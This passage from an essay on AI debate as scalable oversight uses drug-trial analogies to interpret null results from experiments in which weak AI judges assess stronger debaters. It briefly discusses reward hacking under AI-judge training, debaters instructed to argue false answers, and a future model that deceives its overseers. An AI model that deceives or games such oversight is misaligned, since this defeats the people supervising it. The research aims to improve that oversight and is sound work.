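Kenton and colleagues examined this in 2024 by running one debate protocol on both kinds of task. In three of their nine question sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models took turns as judge. The table compares debate with the same judge answering unaided.

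| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | No hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The ninth set used images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process, and debate made no clear difference there either (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to the two middle rows. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters unless some text was hidden from it. The researchers concluded that debate gave little or no benefit over the unaided judge in the right-hand column. The two p-values hardly conflict, although only one falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. If judges were right about 70% of the time on the 640 questions in those five sets,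 the margin of error would be roughly 5 points, or less because both conditions used the same questions. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of two or three points, but not one of 20.

For the hidden-article tasks, the researchers also let the judge read the article. Every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best with the article, so Gemma could have improved on those questions even though the debates didn't help it. The other tasks had no such check, which makes their null results harder to classify.

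Kenton and colleagues themselves suggested an implementation failure. Developers mostly fine-tune models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them, and training them to do it might help. Kenton and colleagues also pointed out that they hadn't trained the debaters, although supporters of debate mainly want to use it in training.

### Choosing the comparison

Debate did better than assigned consultancy on every task, but assigned consultancy is easy to beat. The consultant argues for the wrong answer in half the cases, so a judge who always believes it is right only 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers, which was the right one on 88% of the hidden-article questions, so the same judge would be right 88% of the time. If debate brought that judge to 76%, it would beat assigned consultancy by 26 points and trail open consultancy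 by 12.

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) that beating assigned consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. They consider this worth knowing but of little use for finding the best protocol.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept an AI model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy. In everyday use, nobody tells the model to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, so open consultancy is closer to what people would otherwise do. Elasky and colleagues chose it as their main baseline for this reason, and *Confirmation bias* found it hard to beat reliably.

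Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy, in which one AI argues for the answer it prefers, with open debate, in which a second AI argues against that answer. On tasks where only the AIs could read the source article, judges were more accurate on average with consultancy. But when the AI had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed far more often in a debate. Judges trusted the AI more in consultancy, and because the AI was usually right, this raised their average accuracy even though it made them worse at catching errors. A team that reported only average accuracy would conclude that debate had failed, even though the same data show that it helped judges catch errors.

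Sudhir and colleagues object to open consultancy as a benchmark because its results depend on how today's models behave. In a small test on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A protocol in which the judge always accepts the AI's chosen answer would therefore score very well with a weak judge, although it involves no oversight. The judge would also accept every wrong answer from a future model with reasons to deceive.

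They also object to using an unaided judge as a baseline. When debaters can read a text that the judge can't, debate gives the judge extra information as well as arguments, and judge accuracy doesn't separate the effects of the two.

Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much a protocol rewards an AI for telling the truth:

$$
\text{agent score difference} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}
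$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI argues for it. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is correctly 0.

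Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate scored highest, and consultancy scored worse than the judge's unaided opinion. The test was small, and like most such experiments it used models told to argue for false answers, which may be a poor imitation of a model that deceives without being told to. The measure makes sense for a protocol meant for training, but it's less useful to a team that wants to know whether people will make better decisions with the protocol than without it.

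Another useful comparison is with double consultancy, which gives the judge a separate case for each answer but no rebuttals and so can show whether debate adds anything beyond hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) explains that a one-turn debate is identical to double consultancy for the judge. Judges were equally accurate with both formats before the models were trained, but afterwards they were more accurate with models trained to win debates than with models trained as consultants. The advantage therefore came from what the models learned in training, and an experiment without that training, such as Parrish and colleagues' one-turn study, could not have detected it.

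Elasky and colleagues made a fair comparison of debate with open consultancy for five pairs of models, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs. For the other two, the changes were +1.4 points (p = 0.23) and −0.2 points (p = 0.93). Both of these pairs worked on programming problems, as did one of the three that improved. The problems and the scoring could therefore reveal a benefit from debate, which makes it more likely that the null results came from the models themselves.

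### What could serve as the known drug

The obvious way to check whether the experiment could have shown an effect is to give the judge the hidden source text. If the judge improves when it can read the text, the questions are answerable, the scoring works and the judge can use information. If it doesn't improve, the experiment has failed and its result for debate isn't worth interpreting.

But this control is much weaker than an approved drug, because the text is reliable, whereas one side of a debate is wrong. A judge who can read a story may still be unable to tell which of two debaters is misrepresenting it. So the control shows that the judge can improve, but not that the experiment could detect useful help from an untrusted model.

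The effect is also very large, at more than 40 points for Khan and colleagues' model judge. An experiment with a few dozen questions could detect a gain of that size and still miss a protocol that added 5 points. And many questions in mathematics or programming have no hidden text to give the judge.

Training experiments can use correct answers in a similar way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker AI judge. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution, 74.7% when a critic also argued against it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. If debate had made no difference, the 77.3% result would still have shown that better feedback could raise accuracy by nearly 5 points, but not that a critic's arguments could provide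 that feedback.

The quotations in Parrish and colleagues' one-turn experiment are probably a better control than the full text. The writers chose the quotations and were paid half the time to promote a wrong answer, yet the quotations still made judges more accurate by 4 to 10 points. That gain is also closer to what a useful protocol might add. Kenton and colleagues note that judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments also seem to have done better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. However, judges need a reliable way to check that the quotations are genuine, and they may not have one in the situations that oversight researchers care about.

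For questions without a source text, a team could tell the stronger model the correct answer and ask it for an honest critique. This resembles debate more closely, since the judge has to learn from an AI's argument. But a judge who believes every argument would do very well on this check and then be right only about half the time in a debate. The team could detect such a judge by adding some critiques that argue for the wrong answer and checking whether the judge rejects them.

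## Whether the help reached the judge and was used

A judge who never receives the help, or never uses it, is like a trial patient who never takes the drug. Drug developers measure each step between dose and benefit so that when a drug fails, they can find the step where it stopped working.

### Following a drug from dose to effect

For a drug that acts in the brain, the chain has four links: Pfizer's three pillars, followed by the benefit to patients.

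| Link | Measurement | What a break means |
|---|---|---|
| The drug reaches the target | Concentration in blood or spinal fluid | The dose was too low, the body cleared the drug too fast, or patients didn't take it |
| The drug binds the target | Share of receptors occupied on a brain scan | Enough drug arrived, but it didn't attach well enough |
| Binding changes brain function | Brain's electrical response to sounds (EEG), or cognitive tests | The drug binds without altering the target, or the test depends on something else |
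| Patients improve | Symptoms or everyday ability | If the other links held, the idea itself is in doubt |

If either of the first two links fails, the idea remains untested, and the developer can try a higher dose or a better molecule. Sometimes a link fails simply because patients don't take the drug. Zhu cites estimates that between 4% (in a study of long-acting injections) and 72% of schizophrenia patients fail to take their medication. A blood sample would reveal this.

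A measurement of a later step in the chain can confirm the earlier steps, but not the other way round. If a scan finds the drug on 70% of its receptors, the drug must have reached the brain. Trials routinely collect data on drug levels, but Kelly and West warn that these data poorly predict whether a drug acts on its mechanism.

The measurement can also mislead. Kelly and West review drugs that block LRRK2, an enzyme that is overactive in some people with Parkinson's disease. Developers often check these drugs by measuring the drop in phosphate at one position on the enzyme. But a mutation that disables the enzyme doesn't eliminate the phosphate there, so the drop is only indirect evidence that the enzyme has stopped working. In monkeys and other primates, these drugs also lowered the amount of LRRK2 elsewhere in the body but not in the brain, so samples from the rest of the body could mislead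 a developer about the drug's effect in the brain.

### The same chain in a debate

For a debate to help, the critic must know something that the judge doesn't. The judge must see it, check it and change its verdict, and the changes must make the judge more accurate overall. These steps are a working analogy to drug trials, not an established method, but each could plausibly be measured.

| Link | Measurement | What a break means |
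|---|---|---|
| The critic knows more | Critic's score at telling right answers from wrong, minus the unaided judge's | The critic has little to pass on |
| The judge sees it | Share of critiques that name the flaw and give evidence | The useful part never reached the judge |
| The judge checks it | Share of judgements that work through the objection | The judge ignores the critic or takes its word |
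| The verdict changes | Verdicts that flip once the judge sees the critique | The judge sticks to its first opinion |
| Accuracy rises | Judge's score with and without the critique | Harmful flips cancel out the helpful ones |

For the second link, a critique must give the judge something to check, so an objection that some code "looks fragile" isn't enough, even if it appears in the transcript. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim plus a "witness", which is evidence such as a counterexample or a failing test. The critique is valid only if a verifier with a fixed budget checks the witness and upholds the claim.

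A scoring scheme in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) could be used to check the third link. A model splits a critique into separate demands and labels each one as answered, conceded, partly addressed or dropped, regardless of who is right. The paper applies the scheme to the criticized model's replies, but a team could apply it to a judge's written reasoning.

Counting flipped verdicts for the fourth link can reveal effects that an average score hides. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from a study of debate. In one format, two models each defended their own solution. Compared with showing the judge only the solutions, these debates changed 21% of verdicts, and 76% of those changes made the judge less accurate. If the other changes all helped, the judge's accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. The debates influenced the judge, but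 mostly in the wrong direction, so more persuasive debaters might well have reduced accuracy further.

A changed verdict doesn't prove that the judge checked anything, either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested how easily a passing remark could sway AI judges. The speaker claimed no authority, admitted to having "only skimmed" the work, and suggested a different verdict from the judge's original one. The remark still turned 11% of correct verdicts into incorrect ones on average, ranging from 7% to 14% across judges. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews similar findings, including cases where judges moved towards earlier scores despite being told to disregard them. But judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, so the effect depends on the task and the form of the signal.

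A team could measure this suggestibility with a placebo critique that objects in general terms and offers no evidence. If real critiques flip no more verdicts than placebo critiques do, the judge is probably reacting to the presence of an objection, not its content.

### Five pairings of debater and judge

Elasky and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt to measure several of these links. They used 976 programming problems, with solutions checked by hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from a set called ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle requires the solver to infer a rule from example grids and produce exactly the right output grid.

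A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and argued for its view. The two then exchanged speeches, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The judge could see the problem and the solution in both conditions, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal.

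The critic could agree with the proposer, which makes this a mild form of debate. One commenter on the researchers' online summary thought it was closer to a grader with some added structure than to an adversarial debate, and the researchers accepted that it wasn't adversarial. The results therefore apply to a critic set up to be right, which is an easier case for the judge than a critic set up to win.

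The researchers scored judges with macro-F1. For each class of solution, correct and incorrect, they calculated an F1 score:

$$
F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}
$$

For the "incorrect" class, a hit is an incorrect solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct solution that it rejects, and a miss is an incorrect solution that it accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the correct and incorrect classes. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 75%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.43, because its F1 is 0.86 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones.

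The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores for the critic and the unaided judge are calculated from Elasky and colleagues' published error rates. The unaided judge saw the solution but no arguments.

| Debater / judge | Task | Critic | Unaided judge | Critic's advantage | Gain from debate over consultancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 86 | 66 | +19 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
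| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 90 | 74 | +16 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 74 | 62 | +12 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 74 | 73 | +1 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 73 | 79 | −6 | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |

The intervals for the last two pairings rule out gains above about 4 points. In the other three, most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the first pairing, for example, the judge wrongly accepted 16.0% of all solutions after consultancy and 8.7% after debate.

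Extra text doesn't seem to explain the gain. On the programming problems, the researchers added a second consultant, which defended its own solution. This gave the judge more to read but no independent check on the first consultant's solution. The score barely changed in the first pairing (p = 0.24) and fell by 5.6 points in the weaker Qwen pairing.

The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to look for a failing input. Without these and some related instructions, the judge in the first pairing did about 8 points better after consultancy and only about 1 point better after debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 7.3, so about half of it came from instructions that had lowered the judge's scores after consultancy. The gpt-oss pairing showed no benefit with either set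 of instructions.

Macro-F1 can also create a false difference because, as the same commenter pointed out, it favours judges who give a more even mix of verdicts. If half of the solutions are right, a judge with no skill who accepts half of them at random scores 50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores about 40. In a reply posted under the summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers calculated that this effect could account for only about 1 of the 14 points in the first pairing. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three pairings that benefited, and by about 1 point or less in the other two.

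### Why good checkers didn't always help

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and all five debater models fit that pattern. They solved 60–74% of the problems on their own, but as critics they classified 76–91% of solutions correctly. One might therefore expect the critic to help in every pairing.

This difference is between two of the critic's own abilities, checking and solving, but how much the critic helps the judge depends on how it compares with the judge. The judge may also be good at checking. The gpt-oss judge solved only 59% of the programming problems but correctly classified 83% of solutions without help. Its critic solved more of the problems (68%) but correctly classified fewer of the solutions (80%).

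A critic can also easily appear better at checking than at solving. The same model wrote the solutions, so a critic that endorsed all of them would be right exactly as often as the model solved the problem. Any skill at spotting errors would raise the critic's accuracy above that rate.

In Elasky and colleagues' results, the difference between checking and solving was larger in the three pairings that benefited (about 28, 18 and 16 points) than in the two that didn't (about 12 and 11 points). They conclude that this difference doesn't predict which pairings benefit. They are right that a positive difference isn't enough, since all five pairings had one, but five pairings are too few to rule out that its size matters. Even so, the critic's advantage over the judge is the more plausible explanation.

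### Did the judges fail to use the signal?

Elasky and colleagues also examined whether judges checked what they read. They had Claude Opus use a questionnaire to review samples of the judges' written reasoning. A judge counted as verifying if it did its own work, such as tracing the program, building a counterexample or deriving the puzzle's rule, but not if it only repeated a debater's claim.

| Debater / judge | Verified without a critic | Verified with a critic |
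|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |

Each range covers two formats, one with all the speeches and one without the later ones. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judge did less of its own checking when a critic was present. The researchers interpret these null results to mean that the judge received the critic's signal but failed to use it.

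Two of their transcripts show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total, but it accepted some totals that no tree can have. The unaided judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. When the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for *n* nodes is 2*n* − 1, the judge tried three nodes with a total of three, found that the minimum was five, and rejected the program.

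In the other transcript, from the gpt-oss pairing, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when the correct answer was 1. The critic identified the failing input but got the program's output wrong. In a table of checks, the judge credited the program with a special rule for zero that it did not have, and dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

In the second transcript, the judge clearly fails to use a correct objection, but this is a single case that the researchers chose as an illustration. It also shows how the measurement could go wrong. A judge's written reasoning is an indirect marker, like the phosphate on LRRK2, and a table of invented checks can look a lot like verification. No human reviewer had tested the reliability of Claude Opus's labels. Each rate is also based on only 51 to 89 judgements, which gives a margin of error of about 10 to 13 points, though the fall in the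 gpt-oss pairing is much larger than that.

A more serious limitation is that the tabulated rates cover only correct verdicts. They leave out the debates that matter most for explaining a null result, those in which the critic was right and the judge still reached the wrong verdict. Elsewhere, Elasky and colleagues give some figures for errors. In the gpt-oss pairing, the reviewer found verification in 35% of the judge's errors after consultancy and in none after debate. These figures support their interpretation but don't show how many of the errors followed a sound objection.

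The rates also combine debates where the critic objected with debates where it agreed. The gpt-oss critic endorsed 82% of all solutions. A judge who sees two stronger models agree may reasonably check less, which is different from ignoring an objection.

The main difficulty is that both null pairings also failed at the first link. The weaker Qwen critic was about as good as its judge. Elasky and colleagues describe the gpt-oss critic as within noise of its judge, but its score of 73 lies below the judge's 95% interval of 76 to 82, so it was probably worse. It wrongly endorsed 17.3% of all solutions, compared with 13.0% for the unaided judge. A judge that always accepted this critic's verdict would have scored 6 points lower than one that ignored it.

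A critic with a lower overall score can still catch particular errors that the judge misses, as the input of zero shows. But the judge would need a way to tell good objections from bad ones, and we don't know how much it could have gained by doing so perfectly.

In drug terms, the drug may have been inactive, and the patients may not have taken it. Either problem could have produced the null result, and these data can't distinguish between them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions failed together, so their claim that the judges failed to use the signal goes further than their evidence.

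### Changing the critic and keeping the judge

A crossover design could separate the two problems. In a crossover drug trial, each patient takes both treatments in turn and serves as their own comparison. Similarly, the gpt-oss judge would assess the same solutions twice, once with its original critic and once with a much stronger one.

Suppose the stronger critic scores 90 on these solutions, against the judge's 79. If the judge's score then rises, the original critic's help was too weak. If it doesn't, the judge isn't using help that we know to be good. The experiment would be large enough to distinguish these outcomes even if the judge picked up only half of the new critic's 11-point advantage. That would be a gain of 5.5 points, and Elasky and colleagues calculate that in the gpt-oss pairing they had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 3.3.

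The researchers also kept the critic and changed the judge. Using the stored debates from the first pairing, they replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. The new judge scored 80 unaided, compared with 66 for the old one, and both scored about 84 after debate. The gain over consultancy therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, and with the simpler instructions it fell to 1.9 (p = 0.12).

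That last figure is a null result for a strong judge, with a critic that had been very useful to a weaker one. So a critic's advantage can shrink until the benefit is hard to detect, without the judge becoming much less willing to check. The gpt-oss result could have the same cause. But exchanging the judge doesn't show how the gpt-oss judge would respond to a better critic, because the critic stayed the same.

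Two other experiments come closer to the crossover. In their study of reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues kept a weak judge fixed and used correct labels to train a critic to convince it. The critic learned slowly, and the researchers suggest that the judge may have been "too noisy and stubborn". If so, the judge was the problem, but the critic may also have learned slowly because it had trouble finding the errors.

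Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* also left the judge unchanged. The team generated 50 critiques of each solution and favoured those that most reduced the judge's confidence in it. Adding an ordinary critic generally led to more accurate solutions, but optimising the critic didn't clearly improve accuracy further. This is weak evidence that judges don't respond to better critics, because the optimisation selected for persuasive critiques, which weren't necessarily correct. The main experiment also had only 28 questions and measured the accuracy of the chosen solutions, not of the judge's verdicts.

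All five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings used a critic and judge from the same model family, so the two may share blind spots. When another commenter raised this, the researchers said they would test models from different families. That test could also serve as the crossover if it paired the gpt-oss judge with a critic that clearly outperformed it.

### Checking or copying

In the three successful pairings, the judges verified in at least 91% of the reviewed debates, which suggests that they examined the critic's claims. But after reading the critic, each judge scored within 3 points of it, and a judge that simply copied the critic's verdict would also have matched its score. If the judges had caught the critic's mistakes without adding many of their own, they should have outperformed it.

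In a June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers suspect that their judges are mostly "rubber stamping". They compared each code judge's recall (a measure of how many cases it gets right) when the critic was right with its recall when the critic was wrong.

| Debater / judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 0.52 |
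| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The judge with near-perfect verification rates did worst when its critic was wrong. That looks like copying, but the problems may also have been harder. A strong critic makes mistakes mainly on hard problems, and the judge would probably struggle with those anyway.

A team could remove this ambiguity by again mixing misleading critiques with sound ones, since a judge that copies will follow both. The distinction may not affect the score while the critic is honest, but it matters a great deal for oversight, which aims to supervise models that may be dishonest. If the judge only copies, a team could get the same accuracy by using the critic's verdict directly.

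The update also added mathematics problems. On these, the gpt-oss pairing's judge scored 75 when it saw only the solution, 68 after consultancy and 75 after debate. The proposer's one-sided defence had misled the judge, so debate's seven-point gain over consultancy only reversed that harm. The solution-only score is therefore a better baseline than the consultancy score for deciding whether the critic's information reached the judge.

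### Testing engagement before the main experiment

Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone uses debate to label answers for training. An earlier version of the summary, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes two steps. The auditor first uses a small set of problems with known answers to measure whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The auditor then runs some short debates and reads the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If either test fails, more rounds of debate are unlikely to help.

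This resembles the small studies that drug developers run before phase II to confirm that a drug binds its target. Either step would have flagged both null pairings in advance, but the first is especially useful because it needs no debates.

However, the researchers derived the audit from the same five pairings it explains. There are only ten ways to choose three pairings out of five, so a measure with no connection to debate would have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successes on top. The researchers also considered several measures, which makes a chance match more likely. They call the critic's advantage a hypothesis that their data support rather than an established law, which seems right. It needs a test on new pairings, with the prediction written down beforehand.

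The "small set" may also need to be fairly large. With 976 problems, the margin of error on the gpt-oss judge's unaided score was about 3 points. With 100 problems it would be about 9, and the margin on the difference between critic and judge could be as much as 12. A 100-problem audit could detect an advantage like the 19 points in the first pairing but would often miss a 5-point advantage. A team that abandoned debate after such an audit might discard a useful protocol because of noise.

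The audit also requires knowing the correct answers. Programming problems can be checked with tests, but research proposals and long-term plans, where people most want help with oversight, often have no comparable check. A team could run the audit on similar problems with known answers, but it would have to assume that the critic's advantage and the judge's habits carry over to the original tasks.

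As with the three pillars, even a convincing pass on the audit is necessary for benefit but doesn't guarantee it. The audit should also include a misleading critique, because a judge that writes out plausible checks and then copies the critic could pass the two steps as described.

A team that skipped the audit can still run most of it after a null result, because the debate transcripts are still available, whereas a drug developer can't go back for blood samples it didn't take during a trial. The team can score the critic's stated positions against the correct answers, have the judge assess the solutions without the debates, and review the debates in which a sound objection didn't change the verdict.

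## Whether the dose was right

A drug can reach its target and bind to it, and still fail because the dose was too low. Similarly, a judge may read and check the help it gets, and the experiment may still give a null result because there was too little help. Increasing the dose may fix this, but it can also make matters worse, in debates as well as in drug trials.

### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve shows how a drug's effect changes with the dose or the exposure. Many curves climb quickly at first and flatten once the drug occupies most of its target. Pharmacologists often describe them with this formula:

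$$
\text{benefit} = \frac{E_{\max} \times C}{EC_{50} + C}
$$

Here $C$ is the exposure, $E_{\max}$ is the largest benefit the drug can produce, and $EC_{50}$ is the exposure that produces half of it. Suppose $E_{\max}$ is 8 points on a symptom scale and $EC_{50}$ is 20 units. Then 80 units give a benefit of 6.4 points, 40 units give 5.3, 10 units give 2.7 and 5 units give 1.6. If patients absorb half of an intended 80 units, they lose about a sixth of the benefit. If they absorb half of an intended 10 units, they lose 40% of a benefit that was already small, and a trial could easily miss what remains.

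The curve is also why a comparison between two doses can be hard to interpret. If the doses have similar effects, both may be near the flat top of the curve, or both may be too low to do much. Researchers can distinguish these cases by including a placebo group.

Side effects have their own dose-response curve. The therapeutic window is the range between the lowest dose that helps enough and the highest that patients can tolerate. Some drugs also lose their benefit at high doses, so their benefit curve looks like an upside-down U.

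To find the window, developers run dose-ranging trials, in which they randomly assign patients to placebo or one of several doses. But each dose gets only a fraction of the patients, so the trial may be too small to detect a benefit from any single dose.

### BNC210 for post-traumatic stress

The Australian company Bionomics designed BNC210 to reduce anxiety by dampening the α7 nicotinic receptor, a protein on nerve cells that responds to the chemical messenger acetylcholine. The company had some evidence from a study of 24 healthy volunteers that the drug acted on this receptor. Nicotine increases a particular electrical signal in the brain, and the increase was smaller after the volunteers had taken BNC210 for a week.

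Bionomics then ran a dose-ranging phase II trial, RESTORE, in 193 people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Participants took a placebo or 150, 300 or 600 mg of the drug twice a day for 12 weeks. According to BioCentury's *Bionomics discontinues BNC210 for PTSD after Phase II miss*, the drug did not significantly improve symptoms on CAPS-5, a clinician-rated PTSD scale, and the company stopped developing it for PTSD.

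When Bionomics analysed drug levels in the patients' blood, it found about half the exposure it had expected from tests in healthy volunteers. The drug was a liquid that people absorbed properly only with food. The volunteers had taken it under supervision in a clinic, while the patients took it at home and may have skipped meals or doses. Bionomics couldn't have predicted this from the brain-signal study, because volunteers in that study took 2,000 mg a day in a clinic, while patients in RESTORE took at most 1,200 mg a day. Evidence that a drug engages its target applies only to the dose and conditions tested.

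The company's model also linked higher exposure to greater improvement. It predicted a worthwhile benefit above about 25 mg·h/L, a unit that combines the drug's concentration in the blood with the time it stays there. Bionomics revived the PTSD programme in February 2019 (Sami, 2019, *Australia's Bionomics revives BNC-210 in PTSD following analysis of phase II failure*).

An analysis like this is fairly weak evidence. RESTORE randomly assigned patients' doses but not their exposure to the drug. Patients who take every dose with a proper meal may be less ill or better organised, and might have improved more anyway. Bionomics also had a strong commercial reason to find that its lead drug deserved another chance. But the analysis identified a measurable fault that the company could correct, and it predicted what should happen afterwards.

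Bionomics developed a tablet that people absorb about equally well with or without food. In ten healthy volunteers, 900 mg twice a day produced exposures of 33 to 57 mg·h/L, all above the predicted threshold. The company then tested this dose against placebo in a new 12-week trial, ATTUNE. *BNC210, an α7 Nicotinic Receptor Modulator, in Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Papapetropoulos, Doolin and colleagues, 2024) reports that patients on the drug improved by 4.03 points more on a scale from 0 to 80 than those on placebo (p = 0.048).

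The reformulated drug therefore did what the analysis had predicted, but the result was barely statistically significant. The p-value of 0.048 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points of benefit to almost none. Side effects led 20% of patients on the drug to stop treatment, compared with about 10% on placebo, so there may be little room to raise the dose further. Papapetropoulos and colleagues, most of whom worked for Bionomics, conclude that larger trials are needed to find out how useful the drug is.

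ATTUNE also doesn't prove that low exposure caused RESTORE's null result. RESTORE had about 50 patients on placebo and 48 on each dose. Even if its highest dose had worked as well as the tablets in ATTUNE, comparing it with placebo would have had only about a 50% chance of reaching statistical significance. RESTORE could have failed because the dose was too low, the groups were too small, or both. ATTUNE could have separated these explanations with a third group whose exposure matched RESTORE's, but it tested only one dose.

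### The same drug for social anxiety

Bionomics also tested BNC210 as a single dose for people with social anxiety disorder to take before a stressful event. *A phase 2, placebo-controlled study to evaluate the efficacy and safety* (2025) describes the first trial, PREVAIL, in which 151 adults took placebo, 225 mg or 675 mg before a simulated public speaking task. The trial missed its main goal, according to BioSpace's *Bionomics' PTSD Candidate Clears Phase IIb Study, Stock Jumps 415%*.

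Once again the company looked for a benefit in the data. Psychiatric Times (2025) reports that a later analysis combined both doses, and combined anxiety before the speech with anxiety during it. This produced a difference from placebo with a p-value of 0.044, and the company took the 225 mg dose into a phase III trial, AFFIRM-1. That trial failed on its main measure and its secondary ones, as Fierce Biotech's *Neuphoria nixes social anxiety program and starts strategic review* reports. (Neuphoria Therapeutics is the company that now owns the drug.)

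| Trial | Condition | Dose of BNC210 | Result against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTORE | PTSD | Liquid, 150, 300 or 600 mg twice a day | No clear difference |
| ATTUNE | PTSD | Tablet, 900 mg twice a day | 4.03 points better (p = 0.048) |
| PREVAIL | Social anxiety | Tablet, 225 or 675 mg once | No clear difference |
| AFFIRM-1 | Social anxiety | 225 mg once | No clear difference |

In both conditions, the company reanalyzed a null result to justify another trial. For PTSD, it had found that patients absorbed too little of the drug, and it corrected this before trying again. The social anxiety analysis identified no such fault, and pooling the two doses removed the information that might have shown which was better. Two examples can't establish a rule, and the conditions are different, but a team that wants to repeat a failed oversight experiment should be able to identify a fault it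 measured in the first version and explain how the new one fixes it.

Neuphoria dropped the social anxiety programme in October 2025. It planned to keep evaluating the drug for PTSD, according to BioSpace's *Neuphoria's Social Anxiety Drug Flunks Late-Stage Trial*.

### What could count as a dose of debate

Debate has no unit of dose like the milligram, but a team can give the judge more help by using more skilful debaters, training the debaters, selecting their best arguments, adding rounds, allowing longer critiques, or giving the judge more time. Calling this help a dose is again an analogy, because the researchers who ran these experiments don't describe them that way.

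Testing a narrow range of doses can mislead. In pilot tests, Parrish and colleagues found almost no difference between time limits of 60 and 120 seconds for judges, but nobody can read a 5,000-word story in either time. Both limits were low doses, so the tests can't show how judges would have done with half an hour.

The early evidence on skill comes from Michael and colleagues (2023), who tested debate on questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If the researchers had tested only GPT-4, they would have had a null result and might have blamed debate itself. Unlike a drug, which remains the same molecule, a protocol that failed with 2023's debaters may work with better ones, so null results of this kind can go out of date.

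Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiments pointed to the same conclusion. The researchers optimised AI debaters to be more persuasive, without telling them which answers were correct, and found that judges became more accurate. The optimisation also improved the debaters who argued for wrong answers, so persuasiveness must have helped the truthful side more, at least when debaters could quote from a story hidden from the judge.

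But optimisation doesn't always help. In the literature review of their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues describe an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026) in which optimising the critic added little. The description matches Arcadia Alignment's experiment with 50 critiques per solution, so they are probably the same experiment. If so, the dose was also rather low, because choosing the best of 50 critiques can only find arguments the model already makes fairly often, whereas training can teach it arguments it would otherwise almost never make.

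### Training against a weak judge

Kenton and colleagues tested much heavier optimisation. They trained one model to play two roles on competition-style mathematics problems. As the solver, it wrote a solution, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the share against. The baseline had no critic, so the judge saw only the solution.

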